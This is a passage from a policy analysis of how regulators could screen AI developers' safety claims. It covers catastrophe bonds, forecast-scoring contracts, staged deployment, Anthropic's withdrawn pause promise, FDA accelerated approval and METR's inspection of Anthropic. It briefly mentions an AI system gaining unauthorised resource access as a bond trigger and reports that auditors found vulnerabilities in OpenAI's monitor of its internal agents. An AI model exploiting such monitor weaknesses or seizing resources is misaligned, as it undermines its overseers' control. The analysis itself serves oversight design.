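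An expected loss of 2% a year adds up to nearly 10% over five years, which is close to the bluffer's risk in the licence example. At the proposed rates, a $2 billion bond would cost the bluffer $200 million to $280 million a year, far more than its licence is worth. The competent assessor's 1% risk over five years comes to about 0.2% a year. If investors knew this and applied the same formula, they would charge it $20 million to $28 million a year. At a discount factor of 0.8, five such payments are worth $54 million to $75 million today, so the assessor would sign. If investors couldn't tell the two developers apart and so charged both the higher rate, both would drop out.

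The proposal relies on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent score of each developer's safety practices, to tell developers apart. A developer with a better score would pay a lower coupon. No such index exists yet, although the proposal cites evaluators such as METR whose tests could contribute to one. Investors who trusted the score would have little reason to investigate a system themselves, so the organisation that produced it would do most of the screening, and its errors would affect every bond. A score based on safety practices could also reward a developer for following the right procedures without understanding its system.

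The bond also needs a payment trigger that investors accept. A court's award of damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to resources above a set threshold, would allow faster payment but might not reliably indicate a catastrophe. The proposal would combine the two, so that the measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability releases it. A third option is to pay when total losses from AI across the industry pass a certain level. This avoids arguments about whose system was responsible, but one developer's failure can then trigger a payment that all developers fund.

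Investors may avoid the bonds for reasons unrelated to any developer's competence. An AI disaster large enough to trigger the bond would probably also lower technology share prices, so investors could lose money on both at once. According to the proposal, a failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would be informative, because it could mean that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assumed. But it could also mean only that investors don't understand the risk, in which case even a competent assessor would find no buyers.

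## Commitments made before testing, and disclosure in stages

A developer can usually test its system before deciding whether to sign a safety claim. By then it can act only on its belief about the risk, and a bluffer can hold the same belief without having tested anything. Before the tests, the two may still agree about the risk, but only the developer that will run real tests is about to learn more. A regulator can use that difference by asking developers to sign before they test. An undecided developer then profits from the contract only if it will learn something from its tests.

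### Paying for accurate forecasts

Suppose a system's risk of failing a field trial is either 0.1 or 0.9, and every developer starts out thinking the two equally likely. The regulator offers a contract under which the developer forecasts the probability of failure and receives 0.2 minus the square of its forecast error. The error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the system fails and 0 if it passes. (These numbers are invented.)

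A competent assessor signs, runs its tests, learns that the risk is 0.1 and forecasts 0.1. The system passes nine times in ten, with a squared error of 0.01, and fails one time in ten, with a squared error of 0.81. The average squared error is 0.09, which leaves the developer with 0.11. It earns the same if it learns that the risk is 0.9.

An uninformed developer would learn nothing after signing. Its safest forecast would be 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whatever happens, so it would lose 0.05. Choosing between 0.1 and 0.9 by coin toss would raise its average loss to 0.21. It therefore declines to sign, although it began with the same belief as the competent assessor. Under a single fixed penalty, two developers with the same average belief always made the same decision.

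A formula that pays a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome is called a scoring rule. The average squared error is known as the Brier score, and Olszewski and Peski mention that meteorologists have to keep theirs low enough. If the true probability is p and the developer forecasts f, its expected squared error is

p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

The developer can't change the first term. The second is zero only when f equals p, so an honest forecast always pays best.

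This contract rewards knowledge, not safety, since a developer that correctly forecasts a 90% risk earns as much as one that correctly forecasts 10%. It also fails to deter an uninformed developer that is more than about 78% sure its system is the safer kind, because that developer expects to make money by signing.

### When the honest answer is fifty-fifty

The tests might instead show that the risk is exactly 0.5. A competent assessor that learns this before considering the contract expects to lose 0.05, as the ignorant developer does, so it declines too. The regulator could keep the assessor by raising the base payment from 0.2 to 0.25, but then the ignorant developer would also break even. This is a small case of the impossibility theorem, under which any contract that attracts every informed expert also attracts the uninformed.

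Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2011), in *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued*, responded to the theorem by asking which experts are worth hiring. A regulator that already puts the risk at 50% gains nothing from an expert who confirms it. If the regulator only has to attract experts who would tell it something useful, it can sometimes screen out the rest.

Whether screening works depends on which probabilities are possible. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) explain in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* that the average of the possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each one seems at the outset, must not be a possible probability. If the risk can only be 0.1 or 0.9, and both seem equally likely, the average is 0.5, which no informed developer has to forecast. If 0.5 is also possible, an informed developer may have to forecast it, and the condition fails.

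Some AI risks may have such a gap. For example, the risk from biological weapons could be very different depending on whether a platform runs a filter against them. But a filter that catches half of all dangerous requests would put the risk somewhere in between, and a regulator may not be able to rule that out beforehand.

Signing before testing can help even without a gap. If risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are equally likely, a competent assessor that has not yet tested its system expects to earn (0.11 − 0.05 + 0.11)/3, or about 0.06. It therefore signs, even though it will lose money if it finds a risk of 0.5. The ignorant developer still expects to lose 0.05. This works only if the competent assessor can't back out after a finding of 0.5 and wasn't already almost sure of that finding before it signed.

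Forecasts of rare disasters are a poor basis for such a contract. The average gain from knowing the risk equals the variance of the possible risks, which measures how spread out they are. For risks of 0.1 and 0.9, it is 0.4², or 0.16, which is the difference between earning 0.11 and losing 0.05. For risks of 0.1% and 1%, it is only about 0.00002. If the tests cost $5 million, the regulator would have to charge about $250 billion per unit of squared error before a developer gained by running them. The contract works much better when the outcome is highly uncertain, such as the result of a demanding trial.

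### Experts who can learn

Whitmeyer and Zhang define an expert as someone who can find things out. They cite research on geopolitical forecasting tournaments. In those tournaments, the first forecasts of people who revised more often were no better than anyone else's, but these people looked up more information and became more accurate over time.

In their model, Bob may be an expert, who can run tests after signing, or a charlatan, who can't. Either may start with any belief about which of several theories is true, and each theory gives a probability for every possible outcome. The order is fixed:

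1. Alice offers a contract.
2. Bob accepts or rejects it.
3. If he is an expert and has accepted, he may privately pay for a test.
4. He makes his report.
5. Everyone sees the outcome, and the contract determines what he receives or owes.

The contract has the same form as in the earlier example with ten types of failure: Bob receives a payment u, rules out one outcome and pays a penalty d if it occurs. If m is the probability he gives to the least likely outcome, he expects

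u − d × m

Let α be the highest value that m can take under any belief Bob might hold. With two outcomes, for example, α is 1/2, which m reaches when Bob is completely undecided. The contract is least attractive to people whose m is close to α. The theorem therefore assumes that, for some fixed ε and K, every expert with m close enough to α can run a test that costs at most K and lowers his chance of paying the penalty by at least ε. Alice has to know ε and K because she writes one contract for everybody.

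Under that assumption, Whitmeyer and Zhang proved that some contract attracts every expert who isn't already certain which theory is true, while at least some charlatans strictly prefer to decline. The proof constructs it:

1. Alice sets the penalty d above K/ε. The test then saves an expert at least d × ε, which is more than it costs.
2. She sets the payment u slightly below d × α. A charlatan whose m equals α now expects a loss.
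3. An expert whose m is well below α can accept without testing. An expert whose m is close to α runs the test, and what he saves makes up for the reduced payment.

Their example has two possible outcomes and two theories. In AI terms, the outcomes are that a system passes or fails a field trial, and the theories are that its safeguards are robust or fragile. The system has a 75% chance of passing if they are robust and a 25% chance if they are fragile. An independent pilot study can suggest which theory is true, and it is right 75% of the time.

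A developer that thinks the theories equally likely and can't run the pilot has a 50% chance of paying, whichever outcome it rules out. An expert runs the pilot and rules out the outcome that the favoured theory makes unlikely. If the pilot was right, that outcome occurs with a probability of 1/4, and if the pilot was wrong, with a probability of 3/4. The expert's chance of paying is therefore

3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8

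Suppose the payment is $38 million, the penalty is $80 million and the pilot costs $5 million. The undecided charlatan faces an expected penalty of $40 million, so he expects to lose $2 million and declines. The undecided expert faces an expected penalty of $30 million plus the cost of the pilot, so she expects to gain $3 million and signs. They hold the same belief about the system but decide differently because only the expert can learn more from the pilot.

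The theorem still requires a gap, but a narrower kind than Babaioff and colleagues need. The true chance of passing must not be exactly 50% under any theory, because an expert who was almost certain of that theory would gain almost nothing from testing. But the contract still attracts an expert who is torn between two theories and so believes the chance is 50%.

### Which bluffers still sign

Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can attract experts and turn away every charlatan, whatever he believes. A charlatan could hold any belief that an expert could hold before or after testing. If charlatans would expect to lose from the contract under all those beliefs, an expert would expect to lose too, whatever his tests showed.

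In the pilot study example, the contract turns away very few charlatans:

| How sure the developer is of the theory it favours | Charlatan expects | Expert expects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$2 million | $3 million |
| 60% | $2 million | $3 million |
| 75% | $8 million | $8 million |
| 90% | $14 million | $14 million |

Only charlatans that are at most 55% sure of either theory decline. The regulator could cut the payment to $35 million without losing any experts, and charlatans up to 62.5% sure would then decline too. Larger penalties would screen out more of them, but this form of contract cannot screen out those that are more than 75% sure. Such a developer would stick to its announcement whatever the pilot showed, so it gains nothing from being able to run one.

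A sincerely mistaken developer might be 90% sure that its safeguards are robust when they are fragile. It rules out failure and expects to gain $14 million. Its real chance of paying the penalty is 75%, so it loses $22 million on average. The contract also gives it no reason to run the pilot, because a single contrary result would not change its mind.

The construction also works only if the regulator can collect the penalty. The pilot lowers the undecided expert's chance of paying by 1/8, so at a penalty of $40 million or less it saves the expert no more than the $5 million it costs. A start-up with $30 million to lose therefore couldn't use the contract. The regulator also needs a reasonable idea of what testing costs, since no single contract works for every possible cost.

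Screening can still work if bluffers learn something from testing, as long as experts learn enough more. If free, crude tests cut a bluffer's chance of paying the penalty from 50% to 45%, the bluffer would expect to gain $2 million from the $38 million contract. The regulator could still keep the undecided bluffer out and the undecided expert in, but only with a payment between $35 million and $36 million.

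### A procedure for developers

Whitmeyer and Zhang do not discuss AI, but a regulator could apply their idea to it by asking a developer to go through five steps. The developer could cheat at each step in a different way.

1. **Register.** The developer files the exact version of the system, the tests it will run and the results that will count as failure. It could cheat by running the tests beforehand and registering only the ones it passed, which would put the signature after the evidence again. The regulator can demand the logs of earlier runs and add some tests that the developer has never seen.
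2. **Post the stake.** The developer deposits the penalty, which it gets back within months if all goes well, so the money is tied up for much less time than under a five-year bond. It could cheat by buying a side contract that pays out if it loses the deposit. The deposit would then no longer give it a reason to decline.
3. **Run the tests.** A cheat might train the system on the test questions, repeat a test until the system passes, or submit a safer version than the one it plans to sell. A digital fingerprint of the model file would expose a swap, and outside staff could watch the runs.
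4. **Report.** The developer publishes every registered result and then rules out either a pass or a failure in a limited release. It might leave out a bad run or reclassify a failure as a technical fault. If a missing result counts as a failed one, leaving it out gains nothing.
5. **Widen deployment.** The system goes to a small group of users, then to larger ones if it stays below the failure threshold. A cheat could choose unusually harmless users for the first group, or stretch out a stage that it expected to end badly. The regulator can choose the users itself and let each permission expire on a set date.

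Small stages limit the damage from common faults. Suppose a system gives dangerous advice in 1 in 500 conversations, and its developer has said the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A first stage of 3,000 conversations would contain about six cases, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 400. Without the first stage, a release covering 10 million conversations would contain about 20,000 cases. However, a small release may attract no skilled attackers, and it provides almost no evidence about a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000.

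A developer still needs a stake, even though failing an early stage would deny it the wider licence. A bluffer that stays out has no licence either, so only the risk of losing something it already owns can deter it from entering. The prospect of losing the licence may still make a developer more careful once it has entered.

The licence complicates the contract because a developer receives it whenever the system passes, whether or not the developer understood the system. Suppose every system that passes the limited release gets a licence worth $100 million, whatever its developer predicted. (If the licence required a favourable prediction, developers would have a reason to make one regardless of their tests.) An undecided developer now expects an extra $50 million from signing. To keep the charlatan's loss at $2 million and the expert's gain at $3 million, the regulator has to replace the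 $38 million payment with an entry fee of $12 million. But a charlatan that puts its chance of passing at 52% now expects to gain $1.6 million and signs, though it would have declined without the licence. The more the licence is worth, the less optimistic a charlatan has to be to sign.

A regulator that can't collect money can still offer developers a choice of tests. *Delegating Experiments* (2025) analyses an approver that, like a drug regulator, can neither pay an applicant nor promise approval, but decides which experiments the applicant may run. The approver's best option is to offer a menu of tests. For example, one test might pass 95% of safe systems and 20% of dangerous ones, while another passes 80% of safe systems and 35% of dangerous ones. A developer has a better chance with the first test if it thinks its system is probably safe, and with the second if it thinks its system is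 probably dangerous. The choice therefore reveals what the developer believes, but the menu fails more safe systems than necessary. A developer that sincerely but wrongly believes its system is safe would choose the first test, as would competent developers with safe systems.

### Contracts that follow a record

A regulator that deals with the same developer for years can change the terms as it learns more. Chassang (2013), in *Calibrated Incentive Contracts, Supplementary Material*, extends a theory of contracts for people who can't pay for the losses they cause, such as fund managers. Ideally the investor would charge the manager a share of every loss. Chassang's contracts imitate this over time by reducing how much money the manager controls after poor results and adjusting the rewards so that their total stays close to what the ideal contract would have paid. The extensions cover managers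 who discount the future and managers who aren't fully rational.

An AI regulator could apply the same principle to the number of people a developer may serve. Suppose a developer starts with a limit of 10,000 users, which doubles after each quarter in which its forecasts of faults beat a simple benchmark and halves after each quarter in which they don't. After two years, a developer that succeeds in seven of the eight quarters has a limit of 640,000, while one that succeeds in four is back at 10,000. A guesser with an even chance each quarter has about a 3.5% chance of seven or more successes. This scheme suits developers with little money because it doesn't rely on collecting fines, but a guesser still serves thousands of people while the regulator evaluates its forecasts.

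In one version of Olszewski and Peski's scheme for repeated advice, the test for dismissing an expert is a limit on his average Brier score. Their contracts never require the expert to pay anything, so his lack of money doesn't matter.

It matters whether a dismissed developer can come back. A developer might have nothing useful to forecast in the first month, but know that it will be able to forecast the second month perfectly if the first goes well. If dismissal is final, the regulator has to keep this developer on through the first month. To avoid wasting money on a bad month, the regulator pays only if the month goes well, so it must then pay a lot. Another developer that already knew the month would go well could accept the same terms and be certain of the high payment. If developers can return, the regulator can wait until the second month to hire the first developer. This is why, when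 the parties discount the future, the guarantee that Olszewski and Peski proved depends on the option to rehire. So for ordinary faults, suspending a developer's permission may work better than revoking it permanently.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated finding or event occurs. AI developers have been making such commitments since September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company committed to pausing the development and deployment of its models if they reached a given level of capability before it had the matching safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies then adopted similar frameworks.

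Anthropic set the policy's thresholds before it had the test results, as in the procedure above. But it had posted no stake, and it could interpret and rewrite the thresholds itself.

Part of the policy worked. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as a precaution, although it could not show that its models had crossed the threshold. The company credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters. The safeguards turned out to be affordable, and Anthropic could introduce them without stopping work.

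On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause, mainly because of competition. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses. The company kept its existing safeguards but turned some of its stronger future commitments into recommendations for the whole industry.

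Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish, so a developer that registered one would be testing a system it had already replaced.

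Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. They had already doubted that the company would pause. A footnote in the old policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They thought openly dropping the promise was better than keeping one that the company would not honour, but they worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse.

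A company will keep a promise to pause only if breaking it would cost more. To use invented figures, it will break the promise if pausing would cost $5 billion in lost business and breaking the promise would cost $500 million in lost trust. It can also amend the promise before it crosses any threshold, so that no trigger event occurs. Anthropic made its change before reaching the higher levels, and said so. Its reasons may well be sound, but a regulator relying on the old promise would have had no penalty to collect.

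A regulator could prevent this by freezing the terms for each registered system, so that later amendments apply only to later systems. Anthropic issued three more versions of its policy between February and the end of May 2026, so without such a rule the terms could change several times during a single one-year claim. To deal with competition, the regulator could let the obligations take effect only once all the leading developers had signed. Anthropic's new policy already contains commitments that apply when the company can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

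The policy now relies more on disclosure. Anthropic sets goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and issues regular risk reports. Williams and Freund welcome both but note that the company chooses the goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Outside review of the risk reports is required only in narrow circumstances.

### Drugs that companies sell before the final trial

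For more than 30 years, the United States has used conditional commitments that a regulator can enforce. Under its accelerated approval programme, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on early signs, such as shrinking tumours. In return, the company must run a confirmatory trial to check whether patients live longer or better. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

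Most companies do finish their trials. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* followed 167 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved in this way between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to full approval, 31 had been withdrawn, and 34 were still waiting. The median time was 3.1 years to full approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal. For drugs against other diseases, companies had fulfilled 69 of 86 trial requirements, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*.

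Many confirmatory trials are late. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) found that 54 of the 100 trials completed or due by September 2021 had missed the FDA's deadlines, as HCPLive reported. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found 104 approvals with unfinished trials at the end of 2021. In 35 cases at least one trial had passed its original completion date, and in four the delay ranged from more than five years to nearly twelve.

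Compliance rates depend heavily on who may move the deadlines. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* gives a more favourable count. It classed 22 of the 30 approvals that had waited more than 3.2 years for confirmation as on time, but 12 of those 22 were on time only under a revised schedule. An AI regulator that let developers renegotiate their milestones could likewise report good compliance while the evidence arrived years late. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found that many FDA-ordered studies were still behind schedule or overdue.

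According to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, the most beneficial drugs tend to complete their trials soonest, so doctors and patients should treat a late trial as a warning. One possible reason for the pattern is that a large benefit shows up quickly in the data. Another is that companies profit from delaying trials they privately expect to fail. If a drug earns $200 million a year, each year of delay brings such a company another $200 million, while a company that expects success has much less reason to wait.

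Even a failed trial doesn't always end an approval. Among the drugs for diseases other than cancer, eight approved uses were linked to a trial that failed to confirm a benefit. Other trials later supported three of them. The FDA withdrew only one because of the failure, more than 11 years after approving it. Cancer drugs can also stay on sale for years. The FDA approved one use of the lung cancer drug Zepzelca in 2020 and withdrew it on 30 September 2026, after a trial failed to show that patients lived longer (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*).

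Uncertainty may last longer when the early evidence is weaker. In *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, Du, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied cancer approvals based on trials with no comparison group. By August 2025, 71 of 161 such approvals in the United States had become full approvals, 23 had ended in withdrawal and 67 were still unconfirmed. In China, which began granting them more recently, 78 of 105 were unconfirmed and two had ended in withdrawal. Many of the unconfirmed approvals are recent, so these figures don't mean that most of the drugs will fail.

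None of these studies examined whether the companies understood their drugs, so they can't show that the commitment screened out any company. A company keeps what it earned before a withdrawal, so signing is attractive even to one that expects its drug to fail. The programme does show that when a regulator controls access to the market, companies usually carry out the tests they promised, though often late.

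Since late 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. An AI regulator could go further and make each permission expire by default. A developer might be allowed to serve 10,000 users for 60 days, and have to stop unless it had reported every registered result by then. If it expected a bad result, it would gain nothing by reporting late.

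## Comparing rival assessors and opening the evidence to inspection

Every contract so far has compared one developer's forecast with what later happened. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, by Jorge Barreras and Alvaro Riascos, adds a second forecaster and uses a contract that pays each according to how much more accurate it was than the other. An uninformed developer's pay then depends partly on what its rival knows, and choosing a forecast at random doesn't protect it.

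### Paying the better of two forecasters

Suppose again that a system's risk of failing a field trial is either 0.1 or 0.9. A developer and an outside assessor each forecast the risk, and the regulator scores both by squared error. Each then receives

rival's squared error − own squared error + bonus

In an invented example, each unit is worth $100 million and each forecaster's bonus is 0.05 units, or $5 million. The two differences cancel, so the worse forecaster pays the better one, and the regulator pays $10 million in bonuses whatever happens.

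If the true risk is p, a party that forecasts f against a rival that forecasts r expects

(r − p)² − (f − p)² + bonus

An informed party forecasts p, which makes the second term zero, so the party expects at least the bonus whatever its rival forecasts. It can't gain by lying, because its own forecast doesn't affect the first term. If the true risk is 0.1 and an ignorant rival forecasts 0.5, the informed party expects 0.16 + 0.05 = 0.21, or $21 million. The rival expects to lose $11 million.

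For an ignorant developer that uses worst-case evaluation, the worst rival is one that knows p, because the first term is zero. A forecast of 0.5 is 0.4 away from both possible risks, so the developer loses 0.4², or 0.16, on average. Any other forecast is further from one of the two risks, so its worst-case loss is larger. If the developer tosses a coin to choose between 0.1 and 0.9, its average loss is 0.32. All of these losses exceed the bonus of 0.05, so the developer declines.

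The impossibility theorem for a single expert doesn't apply here. Nature, the expert's imaginary opponent in the proof, can now gain by tossing a coin to choose between probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, because an informed rival knows how the coin landed and forecasts the chosen probability. An uninformed expert who announces the average, 0.5, loses to that rival either way.

The bonus must be less than a quarter of the squared distance between the two possible risks, which is 0.8²/4 = 0.16 in this example. Barreras and Riascos's published proof uses half the squared distance, which is too large. With a bonus of 0.32, a developer that always reported 0.5 would expect to gain at least 0.16. Their conclusion still holds with the smaller bonus.

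Nobody knows an AI system's risk exactly, but a version of the contract also works for experts with partial knowledge. If one assessor knows the risk to within 5 percentage points and another only to within 20, any bonus between 0.05² = 0.0025 and 0.2² = 0.04 attracts only the first. The regulator would need to know roughly what both margins are.

A single field trial is enough to settle the payments, but the contract is no better suited to rare disasters than the earlier forecasting contract. If the possible risks are 0.1% and 1%, the bonus has to be below about 0.00002 units, or $2 million at $100 billion per unit. An assessor that correctly stated 0.1% while its rival stated 0.55% would still owe about $900 million if the disaster happened.

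### When neither forecaster knows

If both forecasters are ignorant and both say 0.5, their errors are equal and each collects $5 million. The contract therefore deters an ignorant developer only if it thinks its rival may be informed. A developer that doesn't judge by the worst case and expects any ignorant rival to say 0.5 will sign if it thinks the chance that its rival is informed is below about 31%.

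Developers who are sincerely mistaken about their risk also sign. A developer that is certain its risk is 0.1 expects to earn at least the bonus. If the risk is really 0.9 and the rival knows it, the developer loses $59 million on average.

The regulator also has to know which risks an ignorant developer considers possible. Barreras and Riascos suggest asking each expert for two forecasts that the expert finds plausible. But an applicant that knew how the regulator calculated the bonus could increase it by naming two forecasts that are far apart.

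Barreras and Riascos summarise mixed results on comparative tests, which pass or fail forecasters without paying them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) showed that if at least one expert is informed, a comparison can pick out that expert with high probability, but it can't reject an ignorant expert whose forecasts happen to be close to the truth. Feinberg and Stewart (2008) found a test that ignorant experts can't pass if the forecasts are of certain types. But Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) showed that two ignorant experts can each independently pass a comparative test, even if the tester has unlimited data.

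These results are compatible because they assume different things about who is being tested. If a regulator already knows one of two assessors is competent, it can compare them to find out which. Otherwise, both may be guessing, and the comparison may show only which one was luckier.

### Assessors with the same blind spot

Two AI assessors may agree because they are both right or because they ran the same tests. Suppose each has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. If they use the same test suite and it causes all their misses, both miss it 20% of the time, and the second opinion adds nothing. The comparative contract does not penalize assessors who make the same mistake. If both forecast a risk of 0.1 when the true risk is 0.9, each still collects its bonus.

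A shared client can have the same effect. A developer that pays both assessors can hire two whose methods suit it, or replace one whose forecast it dislikes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, and that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also proposes waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and urges research into ways of paying auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies they audit.

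Assessors can depend on a developer without taking its money. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for a recent assessment but noted that criticising the company's redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that METR's need for good relationships with companies shaped its judgement calls. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies. That is understandable while companies can refuse access, but a regulator that wants candid comparisons would need assessors that don't rely on a developer's goodwill.

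A regulator could reduce these problems by choosing and paying the assessors itself, requiring them to use different methods, and collecting their forecasts before they talk to each other, much as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case first read it separately.

None of this will worry an ignorant developer unless an outsider can learn how risky its system is. Much of the relevant evidence is in the developer's own files.

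### Checking how a claim was made

Inspection means examining how a developer produced its record or argument, without waiting to see whether the claim fails. Foster and Young argued that reforms to hedge fund managers' pay had to come with openness about their positions. An auditor with access to Oz's accounts could have seen on the first day that he had sold 111 contracts that might ruin the fund. A developer that picked its safety claim at random would have no analysis to show an inspector. The impossibility theorem covers only contracts that depend on what the expert announced and what happened afterwards, so it doesn't rule out screening by inspection.

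Suppose an inspector recognises 80% of baseless safety claims but also rejects 10% of sound ones. The licence is worth $100 million, and a developer that fails the inspection loses a deposit. A knowing bluffer has a 20% chance of getting the licence and an 80% chance of losing the deposit, so any deposit above $25 million deters it. A competent assessor still applies if the deposit is at most $900 million. (This ignores the cost of tying up the money, which is small if the inspection takes only a few months.) The range of deposits that separates the two, from $25 million to $900 million, doesn't depend on how rare the disaster is.

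Inspection can also stop developers who sincerely but wrongly expect to pass. No penalty could deter them without also deterring competent developers with riskier systems. With inspection, mistaken developers still apply, but the inspector rejects them 80% of the time, so the regulator no longer has to rely on developers' own decisions about whether to apply.

The inspector's 80% success rate is an assumption, and it would be lower for any flaw that the developer and the inspector both overlook. Inspectors may also see only what a developer shows them. Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much an auditor has to take on trust. The first is the best of current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor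 the fourth is feasible yet.

Even so, inspectors have found faults before any disaster exposed them. Bot Mutiny reports that in a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

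### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

METR carried out a more extensive inspection at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around fifteen interviews and studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw data on training and computing power, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's own list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion.

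METR published two documents on 5 November. One of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examines a section of the public report that Anthropic issued in August. METR also read a private version. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

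The public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

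A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

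No deferred penalty would have caught the understatement in August. The public statement may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, and nothing had gone wrong that could trigger a penalty. METR noticed the problem because it could compare the company's public statement with the company's private writing.

The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates how fast Anthropic's models are improving. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential details that might help competitors speed up their own work. According to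 Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Readers of the assessment are therefore in much the same position as a regulator judging a developer's safety claim. They have a conclusion from someone who knows more than they do, and they can't see most of the reasons for it. METR is easier to trust than a developer because it has no product to license, but it isn't free of conflicts of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

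### Who controls publication

The public learns little from an inspection if the developer can suppress an unfavourable report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines another part of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers who see only published reviews can't know whether a company with a veto has blocked others, just as readers who see one passed test can't know how many the developer ran.

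Anthropic has since given up its veto over reports by six METR staff, though it can require narrow redactions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that the six had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced comparable agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Both companies still decided which assessors to let in, and no law required them to let in any.

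In its November reports on Anthropic, METR could at least disclose that the company had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. Readers can then treat missing evidence with suspicion, but assuming the worst about all of it could be unfair. Evidence that would help a competitor may be good or bad news about safety, and METR said that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive.

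A regulator doesn't need the full report to be public if it can read the report itself. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a summary or redacted version and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full METR report and endorses another writer's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, but Mowshowitz writes that it hadn't done so for the August report.

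### Audits in exchange for protection from lawsuits

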